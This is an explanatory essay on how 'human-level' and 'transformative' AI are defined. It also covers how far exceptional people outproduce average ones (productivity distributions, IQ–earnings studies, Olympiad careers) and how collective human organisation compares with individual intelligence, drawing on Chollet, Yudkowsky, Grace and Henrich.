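# Would human-level AI transform the world or only match ordinary people?

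## What do "human-level" and "transformative" mean?

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that matches a human on most cognitive tasks, such as reading, reasoning, planning and learning a new skill. Researchers often call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Many of the largest AI organisations hope to build it within a decade, and many people in the public debate about AI assume that it would remake the economy and upset the balance of power.

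Taken literally, that assumption is odd, because the world already has about eight billion people, and one more of average ability makes no difference that an economist could measure. A machine of average ability should make no more difference. The usual reply is that nobody would stop at one machine, because its owners could copy it, speed it up and have the copies work together, which nobody can do with a person. Whether this reply succeeds depends partly on what the machine has matched, and people use "human-level" for at least three different things.

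### Which humans?

The lowest standard for human-level AI is the average person. A median-level AGI is a general AI about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. A higher standard is someone near the top of their field. Other writers use an organised group as the standard, such as a company or a whole research field, whose thousands of members divide the work and build on one another's results.

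*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that "the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point. It also argues that humans aren't general in any formal sense, since each person is good at the narrow range of tasks that life has trained them for. It concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and no basis for a theory. For practical purposes, though, writers can fix the problem fairly simply by saying which humans they mean.

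*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, starts from a popular definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized this definition of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. It doesn't specify which tasks or which people. The paper proposes a scale that compares AI systems with adults and covers both single-task programs and general ones.

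| Level | Performance | A single-task program at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Apple's voice assistant |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
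| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system is rated at a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at some things and poor at a few others. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the current language models as Emerging, while other researchers were already calling the same models AGI. Morris and colleagues also thought that a Competent AGI might bring rapid social change.

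The percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill. To rate a system's written English, for example, an evaluator would compare it with people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the Competent level harder to reach than it sounds. If the tasks include specialist skills such as accountancy and translation, the system has to match the median accountant at accountancy and the median translator at translation, which very few people could do.

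A later framework from Google DeepMind uses a broader comparison group. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI systems against a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and work out what share of the sample a system beats on each. They think a system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample at anything.

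A machine that passed even the median version of this test would be some way above the average person, because few people beat the median on all ten faculties. If scores on the faculties were statistically independent, someone's chance of doing so would be one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. The real share must be larger, because human abilities tend to go together. It would be 1 in 11 if scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5.

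Human-level AI is also likely to be far above average at some things. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, pointed out that a machine at least as good as a human at every mental skill would in practice be much better at many of them, and might look "very super-human" as soon as it met that standard. Because of this uneven ability, which many writers call jaggedness, no AI is likely to resemble an average person closely, whatever its average score.

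*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of intelligence, weights each at 10%, and adds up the results. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. A full score corresponds to a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered all the tested abilities, which is more than a university degree guarantees but less than the combined knowledge of all educated people. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything new, which would severely limit its use.

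### Parity with the best

Other definitions set a much higher bar. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Morris and colleagues match this to their Exceptional level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several widely differing definitions that forecasters use. One covers systems that can carry out most professions as well as a "typical human". Another, "top human-expert dominating AI", covers systems that equal or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and adapting to new situations. Two forecasters using different definitions could agree about the technology and still give dates for "AGI" that are years apart.

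Matching the best human at every task is a higher bar than matching one exceptional person. A great physicist may be a mediocre lawyer, and no one person equals the best physicist, the best lawyer and the best novelist. The post *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* objects to definitions that set this bar because they present AGI as a human milestone, and people then call it distant because current models miss a threshold that almost no human meets either. This objection to the word "human-level" seems right, but the high bar can still be useful because a machine's effects depend on what it can do, not on what it is called.

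### Parity with an organisation

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This widely used definition does not make clear whether the comparison is with individuals or with people working together. Morris and colleagues place superintelligence at the top of their scale, where a system outperforms every individual human. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) instead requires it to outperform organised groups of people.

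Genewein and colleagues define AGI as median human ability on most cognitive tasks (the Competent level). Superintelligence, by their definition, must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, a group the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 years of full-time work. The AI must reliably do better than such a group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

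The experts may use only the technology and culture of 2010. Better tools make people more capable, and without a cut-off date the experts could in principle build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues considered another test, which would count an AI as superintelligent once adding a large group of humans no longer improved its results. They rejected it partly because people with good AI tools could go on contributing for a long time, so the test might be far harder to meet.

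A wide gap separates the median individual from the expert organisation. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level, but no higher, across a broad range of tasks would fall between their two definitions and would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. Much of the disagreement about "human-level AI" concerns systems in this gap.

### Defining AI by its effects

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is based on AI's effect on the world and does not require any particular level of ability.

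Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found this and three similar definitions too vague, and they looked to economic history for something sharper. They separate three levels of change:

- A technology can have an extreme effect on one important part of life. Nuclear weapons did this to war and international relations, though they have few other uses.
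- A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads through most of the economy and makes many further inventions possible.
- The agricultural and industrial revolutions changed the basic conditions of human life. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world output and the capacity to make war over four thousand years, and both curves turn sharply upwards around the industrial revolution. No single technology has had as broad an effect on these measures.

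They argue that the change at every level has to be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the necessary will, knowledge and resources. Removing electricity now, for example, would probably kill a catastrophic number of people. Karnofsky's definition corresponds to the level of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which is what "transformative AI" usually means. In many business reports, AI "transforming" an industry refers to a much smaller change.

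*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI by its effect on total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports the definition, transformative AI increases the growth of this measure "by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages". The multiple applies to the growth rate, not the level of productivity. If productivity normally grew by 1% a year, it would double in about 70 years. At three times that rate it would double in about 23 years, and at five times in about 14.

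Some proposals set a much higher threshold. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an earlier draft of the agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, mentions 30% annual growth in total output, about ten times the average since industrialisation began. An economy growing at that rate doubles in under three years. So "transformative" also covers a range, though a narrower one than "human-level". A growth threshold also misses some changes that matter, such as an AI giving one country a decisive military advantage without affecting productivity. That AI would still count as transformative under the political scientist Allan Dafoe's 2018 definition, which covers advanced AI that could radically change "welfare, wealth or power".

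### How ability and effect come apart

An AI can have very large effects without matching a person at everything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a system that cannot fold clothes or drive a car, and so fails some definitions of AGI, but is still a national security concern because of its skill at cyberattacks or virology. Economic value does not require general intelligence either. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has earned billions of dollars without it, so they reject defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, a definition OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered.

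AI could also be human-level without being transformative. AI Impacts separates AI that can reproduce a human's work at any price from AI that can do so at a human's price. Suppose one running copy of a model, called an instance, did everything an average office worker does but cost ten billion dollars a year. It would meet the definition of median-level AGI, but hardly any employer would want it. Law, ethics or public resistance might also keep a cheap system out of use. Morris and colleagues therefore define AGI by what a system could do, not by how it has been deployed. This is sensible for measuring technical progress, but it means that the arrival of AGI implies nothing definite about wages, growth or power.

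Some descriptions of transformative AI blur the distinction by including exceptional ability in the definition. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, written by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek for a conference in September 2025, offers economists a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The paper takes his "country of geniuses in a data center" to mean millions of systems, each at or beyond the level of the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field and working 10 to 100 times faster than any human. A forecast about such systems is not evidence about what machines of median ability would do, even in the same numbers.

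### The main positions

The expectation of large effects now reaches well beyond AI companies. In July 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), a group of economists and AI researchers that included sixteen Nobel laureates warned that increasingly capable AI could reshape the economy at unprecedented speed. On what human-level AI in particular would do, the main positions are these:

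- Human-level AI may prove to be a "normal technology", in the phrase of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt.
- Median ability is enough to transform the economy, provided that the machines are cheap and their owners can run them in very large numbers.
- Median ability is not enough in any quantity, because the advances that change the world depend on exceptional people.
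- What matters most is whether many instances can work together as a good organisation does, and the ability of each one is secondary.
- Even unlimited intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption, as the economist Ben Jones argues in a paper that Agrawal and colleagues summarise.
- Human level would be a brief stage, because such a machine could help to build a better one, and so on up to superintelligence, a possibility that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom describe in their 2016 survey of experts, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*.
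- The threshold itself is a distraction, and governments should watch for particular dangerous capabilities, which is the view of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

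## How much more do exceptional people produce than average ones, and how much of the gap is intelligence?

The larger the share of important work that comes from a few exceptional people, the less of it a median-level AI could do. Psychologists and economists have measured individual output in many occupations. Their estimates of the gap between exceptional and average people differ widely, partly because people differ more in some kinds of work than in others, and partly because researchers disagree about what to count.

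### Output in ordinary jobs

*Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) compared jobs that require low, medium and high levels of information processing. It estimated that the standard deviation of output, which is roughly how far a typical worker falls from the average, was about 19% of average output in the simplest jobs, 32% in jobs of medium complexity and 48% in the most complex ones. The figures for sales jobs were considerably larger.

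If output follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two thirds of workers are within one standard deviation of the average. Under that assumption, someone one standard deviation above average in a simple job produces about 1.5 times as much as someone one standard deviation below. In a complex job, the ratio is nearly 3. Having only average workers therefore reduces output more in engineering than in packing boxes.

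The most famous claim of this kind is about programmers. In 1968 Sackman, Erikson and Grant reported that, among twelve experienced programmers, the slowest took up to 28 times as long as the fastest to debug a program. Their figure is one origin of the legend of the "10x programmer". Lutz Prechelt, a computer scientist who reexamined the data three decades later, called the figure incorrect and misleading. It also compares the fastest programmer with the slowest, rather than with an average one. A single programmer who gets stuck can make that ratio enormous even if the fastest is only twice as fast as a typical colleague.

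### Bell curves and heavy tails

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that individual performance follows a Pareto distribution, also called a power law, rather than a bell curve. A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Their field had assumed a bell curve for decades, and some researchers had even forced it on the data by making supervisors grade on a curve or by dropping unusually productive workers. O'Boyle and Aguinis compared how well the two distributions fitted 198 samples, covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes.

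Their largest study counted the papers that 490,185 researchers published in the top five journals of 54 fields between 2000 and mid-2009. The Pareto curve fitted better than the normal curve in every field. In agriculture, the normal curve predicts that about 35 of the 25,006 authors would have ten or more papers, but 460 did. Of 3,313 people nominated for Grammys, 64 had more than ten nominations, while the normal curve predicts five. For politicians, the Pareto curve fitted better in only 31 of 42 samples.

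Some of these samples could hardly have produced a bell curve. They include only researchers who published at least one paper in a leading journal, so everyone who tried and failed is missing. The average author had fewer than two papers, and every co-author received full credit for a shared paper.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, generalised this sort of objection. They listed seven conditions that a measure must meet before anyone can infer the distribution of job performance from it. Among other things, it should cover the full range of workers (not just the successful ones), refer to a fixed period, compare people in similar jobs, and combine many pieces of behaviour. In data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations, the normal curve fitted better when the measures came closer to meeting these conditions. They concluded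 that large departures from the curve are often artefacts of measurement.

I think the two sides are partly talking about different things.

Beck and colleagues focus on what workers do, while O'Boyle and Aguinis count the results. Two chemists may work equally well all year, yet only one may find a useful compound. An employer appraising them should care about how well they worked, but the compound matters more for effects on the world, even though finding it takes luck as well as skill.

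Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, compared the power law with six other curves. Their 229 samples covered about 625,000 people, including bank tellers, call-centre staff and grocery checkers as well as writers and athletes. In 75% of the samples, the most likely shape had an exponential tail, which thins out more slowly than a bell curve's but much faster than a power law's. This result contradicts the strongest form of Aguinis's earlier claim.

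Joo and colleagues also match each shape to a process that could produce it. A pure power law suggests rare shocks, in which someone's output suddenly leaps. A lognormal curve suggests that each gain makes the next one larger. The exponential tail suggests that some people add to their total at a higher steady rate than others. After two decades, a scientist who publishes three papers a year will be 40 papers ahead of a colleague who publishes one a year, even without any exceptional insight.

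### What an average workforce would lose

The estimate of how much the best people produce depends heavily on the assumed distribution of output. Suppose output in a complex job is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 48% of the mean. The top 1% of workers are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so they produce about 2.3 times the mean (1 + 2.67 × 0.48).

Now suppose output follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, so the number of people who produce more than a given amount falls to a quarter each time that amount doubles. The top fraction *p* of workers then produces a share of total output equal to the square root of *p*. The top 1% produces √0.01, or 10%, of the total, so their average output is ten times the overall mean. An exponential distribution falls in between. The table gives output as a multiple of the mean.

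| Distribution of output | Top 1%, on average | Top one in a million, on average | Median worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, standard deviation 48% | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.00 |
| Exponential | 5.6 | 14.8 | 0.69 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.71 |

The size of the gap depends on the exponent as well as the shape of the distribution. With a Pareto exponent of 3, the top 1% produce on average 4.6 times the mean, and with an exponent of 1.5 they produce about 22 times the mean.

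Suppose that an employer replaced everyone with copies of the median worker. Under the normal curve total output would not change, because the median equals the mean. Under the Pareto curve it would fall by 29%, and the employer would need 41% more copies to make up the loss. So a modest number of extra copies can replace even a very heavy tail if output simply adds up, as it does for parcels delivered or invoices processed. The loss is serious where output doesn't add up, and there the one-in-a-million column matters most. Under the normal curve the world's most productive people are about three times as good as the average, and a workforce without them would hardly be worse. Under the Pareto curve each of them produces as much as a thousand average people, but that doesn't tell us whether a thousand average people could do the same work.

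### Why pay exaggerates differences in ability

Researchers often use income as a stand-in for output because tax records cover almost everyone. This is misleading at the top of the scale, for a reason the economist Sherwin Rosen explained in his 1981 paper on the economics of superstars. His argument applies only when customers won't accept more of a worse product in place of a better one, as ten mediocre concerts don't make up for one great one, and when the seller can serve a huge market at little extra cost.

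If a million listeners will each buy one album for $10, and all of them think one singer is 1% better than another, the better singer can sell recordings to everyone and earn $10 million while her rival earns nothing. If both had to sing in person, the same 1% difference in ability would still let the rival make a living in the halls that the better singer had no time to visit.

Her income also overstates what the world would lose without her, since listeners would buy the rival's album and enjoy it 1% less. But a small edge can sometimes be worth a great deal. An engineer who cuts the fuel consumption of every airliner by 1% may be only slightly better than her colleagues, but if nobody else would have found the method, the world would have missed billions of dollars in savings without her. The value of widely used work depends as much on the number of users as on the ability of the person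 who did it.

High pay may also have little to do with ability. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm and colleagues used Swedish records of workers' cognitive and non-cognitive ability to study the surge in financial-sector pay. They found no evidence that talent in finance had improved, either on average or at the top. They attribute the surge to rising rents, which are earnings above what it would take to keep workers in the job.

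### Test scores and income

Psychologists measure intelligence with tests of reasoning and scale the results so that the average IQ is 100 and the standard deviation is usually 15. Tarmo Strenze's 2007 meta-analysis of studies that followed people over time found that test scores had a correlation of about 0.2 with later income and above 0.5 with education. The income correlation means that differences in scores account for only about 4% of the variation in income.

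A single correlation could hide a different pattern among the highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, examined this using Swedish records of 59,000 men who had taken a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Ability showed a similar but weaker plateau as occupational prestige rose. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability.

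The researchers suspect that luck and social background decide who reaches the very top, but they studied only cognitive skills, and only among men in Sweden (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

The economist Marko Terviö repeated the Swedish analysis with similar Finnish records and found no plateau. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), average ability rises faster and faster towards the top of the earnings scale, and 29% of the top 1% of earners had the highest of nine possible test scores. He then worked with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg to compare Finland and Norway, using records of more than 350,000 men in each country. According to their abstract, reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1% of earners were one standard deviation above median earners in ability in both countries. Terviö called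 the difference from Sweden "a mystery".

Despite the dispute, the studies agree that in all three countries the top 1% of earners score about one standard deviation above the middle, a level that roughly one person in six reaches. Ability also varies widely among people who earn the same. In Finland, a man who outscored three quarters of the men near the bottom of the earnings scale would be slightly above the median for men at the 80th percentile of earnings. High earners differ from other people in personality as well as intelligence. Terviö found almost the same relationship between earnings and scores on a personality test that covers traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation.

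None of this reveals much about very high intelligence. The Swedish test uses a nine-point scale, and the top score covers everyone above an IQ of about 126 (1.75 standard deviations above average), so a man with an IQ of 130 and a man with an IQ of 170 would get the same score. To learn whether greater ability leads to greater success, one also has to sort people by ability and then look at their careers, rather than the reverse. When Terviö did this, earnings rose with ability across the whole range, and slightly faster near the top. He also cites a Finnish study by Aghion and colleagues, in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test had become inventors, compared with fewer than 1% of men who scored below the median.

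### Achievement within the top 1%

To separate the very able from the exceptional, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that began in the 1970s, gave children of about 13 the SAT, a university entrance test for students some four years older. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 of these children, all in the top 1% of ability, into four groups by score and compared their accomplishments more than 25 years later. The groups did not do equally well. Since the top 1% begins at an IQ of about 135, this suggests that ability still matters above 130, and Lubinski and Benbow call the supposed threshold there an illusion.

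People with IQs of 160 or more have done very well by ordinary standards. Vanderbilt University (2014) reports on about 320 of them at age 38. About 44% had doctorates, compared with 2% of the general population, and together they had published 392 papers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Makel and colleagues (2016), in *When lightning strikes twice*, checked the result on 259 equally gifted people identified separately by Duke University. By age 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% held patents.

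The advantage over people who are merely very able is less clear. In the Duke group, 4.3% had tenure at a research-intensive university. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell) followed two larger groups from the top 1% for about four decades and found that 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. The Duke group was younger and had less time to earn tenure, but the figures are still close. Doctorates are also an imperfect measure of achievement, because universities select students partly with tests like the SAT, which builds in some of the link between test scores and doctorates.

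Mathematics offers a sharper test, because the International Mathematical Olympiad ranks the best teenage problem-solvers from around the world on six problems worth 42 points in all. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000 and compared their scores with their later careers. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications, 4.3% more citations and a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate. Even within this elite, a difference of one standard deviation, or 11 points, corresponds to about a third more publications and 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the best predictors.

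The gap is much wider for the highest honours. Agarwal and Gaule found that, among people with doctorates in mathematics, Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject, as graduates of the ten leading departments. That ratio is imprecise because only about nine Olympiad participants (0.2%) won the medal. Its age limit of 40 also favours people who excel early. But *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) found a similar pattern for a wider set of prizes. Medallists from the international science Olympiads, about 1,000 students a year, go on to win 10% of the most prestigious science prizes. Three in 100 gold medallists in mathematics win one, which is 60 times the rate for alumni of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A 2024 draft of the study gave figures of 5% of prizes and about one gold medallist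 in 50, so the exact rates are uncertain.

A weak correlation can produce large differences at the extremes, so these ratios can be consistent with a correlation of 0.2 between intelligence and income. Suppose that test scores and achievement both follow normal curves and have a correlation of 0.3. Someone two standard deviations above average on the test is then 2.3 times as likely as someone with an average score to be in the top 16% for achievement, and 7 times as likely to be in the top 1 in 740. Intelligence can therefore explain little of the difference between ordinary careers and still strongly affect who makes the rarest contributions.

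Olympiad scores don't measure intelligence alone. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean problem-solving ability in the teenage years, whether innate or gained through practice, and the people who train hardest for a contest may also be the ones who love the subject most. Even so, 97 of every 100 gold medallists win no major science prize, and 90% of the prizes go to people who never won an Olympiad medal.

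### Does impact stop rising at an IQ of 130?

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the Keras machine-learning library, argued against the idea that an AI slightly more capable than humans could rapidly improve itself until it far surpassed them. Part of his case was that exceptional intelligence does little even for people. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely*, he accepts that someone with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to succeed than someone with an IQ of 70. But he says there is no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a greater impact in their field than someone with an IQ of 130.

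Chollet relies on Strenze's meta-analysis and on examples. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had an IQ of 124. Chollet says that about 50,000 living people have an IQ of 170 or more, and he asks how many of them will solve a problem even a tenth as important as Watson's.

Strenze's figure is a correlation across the whole range of scores, so it can't show whether the benefit stops at some point. The evidence on scores above 130 goes against Chollet. Lubinski and Benbow found differences in achievement within the top 1%, and the Olympiad results suggest the same, although the Olympiad doesn't measure IQ. Neither source compares 130 directly with 170, and too few people score 170 for a reliable comparison.

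His examples are weaker still because moderately high scores are far more common than very high ones. On a normal curve, more than 600 million living people have IQs between 120 and 135, over 10,000 times as many as the 50,000 in Chollet's top group. Even if each person in the top group were a thousand times as likely to make a discovery like Watson's, most such discoveries would come from the larger group. Feynman's score may also be a poor guide to his ability. Agarwal and Gaule mention a reported average IQ of about 140 for physicists with doctorates, and Feynman's real ability is unlikely to have been well below that.

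Chollet's broader claim, that intelligence achieves little without the right surroundings, has better support. Olympiad participants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer mathematical papers than participants from rich countries with the same score, and received 56% fewer citations. This may be partly because they preferred better-paid careers, but poorer universities and a lack of money probably also contributed. Most people with IQs above 160 have successful careers but do not transform their fields.

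Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet's essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had written that if the brain were the decisive factor, people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable. Yudkowsky quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's response, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" But his main objection was that people are so alike that the differences between them are a poor guide to what intelligence can do.

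Yudkowsky bases this on genetics. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, and half the population carried each one. Only about one person in 1,000 would inherit all ten, so natural selection could hardly favour the combination. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species, and Einstein could not have had much mental machinery that other people lack. His brain was also not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than theirs. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine in slightly different sizes.

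The achievements of the cleverest human therefore set no upper limit for machines. Treating them as a limit, he says, would be like looking at the cleverest chimpanzee and concluding that no human would ever walk on the Moon. He adds that von Neumann's career is weak evidence either way. A mind with a brain 100 times the size of von Neumann's, thinking a million times faster, might do extraordinary things, but the real von Neumann would have been no more impressive if that were true.

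Yudkowsky's clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days, without studying any human games, and became far better than any human player. No person could have reinvented centuries of Go strategy alone, so in Go, at least, human ability was not the upper limit. Go is an unusually favourable case because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and play millions of games against itself, whereas a chemist has to wait for each experiment. Yudkowsky doesn't think Go is sharply different from more general problems, but he accepts that others might dispute this.

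His reply shows that human limits don't imply machine limits, but it doesn't estimate how much more a machine would achieve with extra intelligence. If the average person and von Neumann have almost the same mental machinery, engineers may need little further work to get from median-level AI to von Neumann's level, even where the difference in output is very large.

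## Why can organised groups do what no individual can?

If people have almost the same mental machinery, as Yudkowsky argues, something else must explain why people today can split atoms while people in the Stone Age could not. The human brain stopped growing at least 200,000 years ago, as the cultural evolution researchers Henrich and Muthukrishna note in *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023). For nearly all the time since, people lived in small bands and gathered wild food, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago. So most of the growth in human power must have come from what people built up together.

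### Grace's argument

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, uses this history in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) to question a common argument about existential risk ("x-risk"), the danger that AI destroys humanity. The argument is that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so a machine more intelligent than a person would dominate people. Grace thinks this is wrong about where human power comes from.

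Grace imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from across the oceans. Bob's power comes mostly from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. He also has banks, instant messaging and world trade, which let him cooperate with millions of strangers. Without all this, she says, human-level intelligence achieves "nearly nothing. A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

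She then asks what extra intelligence gets someone in a modern society. Bob's work buys him a small share of the technology that everyone produces together. If he were twice as clever, he might earn a larger share, but his phone would not be twice as good, because a whole industry makes phones. For the same reason, an AI somewhat smarter than one person wouldn't have technology somewhat better than humanity's. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. A machine slightly better than von Neumann might save a good deal of the effort on one such project, but it couldn't replace everyone on all of them.

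The relevant comparison for an AI is a human organisation with its tools, and those tools keep improving. An AI that made pictures by itself would have been far faster than an artist in 2015 but, Grace suggests, hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. About a decade earlier, an article in The Conversation similarly proposed comparing AI with humanity's collective intelligence instead of a single brain.

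Grace allows for exceptions. A large set of AI systems could together outdo a large number of people, and a single system could outdo everyone in a field where progress depends on the best individual. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10, the first machine to solve a 10 surpasses all of humanity while being only slightly better than the best mathematician.

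Her comparison of Alice and Bob holds the brain constant and changes the society, so it can show that society matters enormously, but not that brains matter little. Chimpanzees also live in groups, but no number of them would build a reactor. Ability and organisation probably multiply each other, in which case better brains would help a society far more than they would help a hermit.

### The collective brain

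Henrich and Muthukrishna call a population's network of minds its collective brain. They argue that inventions mostly recombine ideas already in circulation, so the rate of invention depends on how many people there are, how well they are connected, how reliably they teach one another and how differently they think. Several people independently came up with calculus, the telephone and natural selection, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already available and that no one person was essential. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* even says that a society needs a particular innovator no more than a thought needs a particular neuron. Calculus didn't depend on Newton, because Leibniz also invented it, but both were exceptional mathematicians.

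Henrich published a model in 2004 of how population size could affect technology. In each generation, learners try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most of them do worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or talent, and the next generation copies the best of those. The change in average skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Here α is the average loss in copying, β measures how much the learners' results vary, N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ε is a constant of about 0.58. Skill improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − ε). This threshold is about 83 people if α is five times β, 616 if it is seven times β, and 4,550 if it is nine times β. A population that shrinks below the threshold gradually loses the skill. Because the change in skill depends on the logarithm of N, growing from a hundred people to a thousand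 helps as much as growing from one million to ten million.

Laboratory experiments give the idea mixed support. In one by Henrich, Muthukrishna and colleagues, volunteers learned from earlier volunteers how to tie climbing knots or edit an image, then taught the next ones. In the last generation, the worst performer among those with access to more teachers beat the best among those with fewer. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) found the opposite with paper planes. Flight distances improved over the generations when each person saw one earlier design, but not when they saw two or four, perhaps because the extra designs were too much to keep in mind.

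Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd looked for the effect outside the laboratory in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They compared the tools that ten Pacific island societies used for fishing and gathering shellfish around the time of early European contact. They measured complexity by counting each tool's working parts. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef had one part, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever had 16. The larger societies had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds of tools, while Malekula, in what is now Vanuatu, had 1,100 people and 13 kinds. Contact with other islands also seemed to help. Four of the five well-connected societies had more kinds of tools than expected for their population, compared with one of the five isolated ones.

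Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute the general claim in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside a rival explanation, such as the risk of food shortages. Only two, Kline and Boyd's and one of small-scale food producers, supported population size as an explanation. Vaesen and colleagues also rejected Henrich's main historical example, Tasmania, where people supposedly lost complex skills after rising seas cut them off from Australia. The only tools Tasmanians are known to have given up were bone points, which were easier to make than the baskets and canoes they went on making.

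Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the model concerns the number of people who share information, which a census doesn't measure. A band of 50 hunters in regular contact with its neighbours may belong to a pool of thousands. This is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless someone measures the contact. The Pacific islands come closest to a proper test because the ocean separates them, but the sample includes only ten.

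Much of this dispute doesn't affect Grace's argument. Vaesen and colleagues object that larger societies may have better tools because their members specialise, not because they have more skilled people to copy. If so, Henrich's model is wrong, but the advantage still comes from belonging to a large group.

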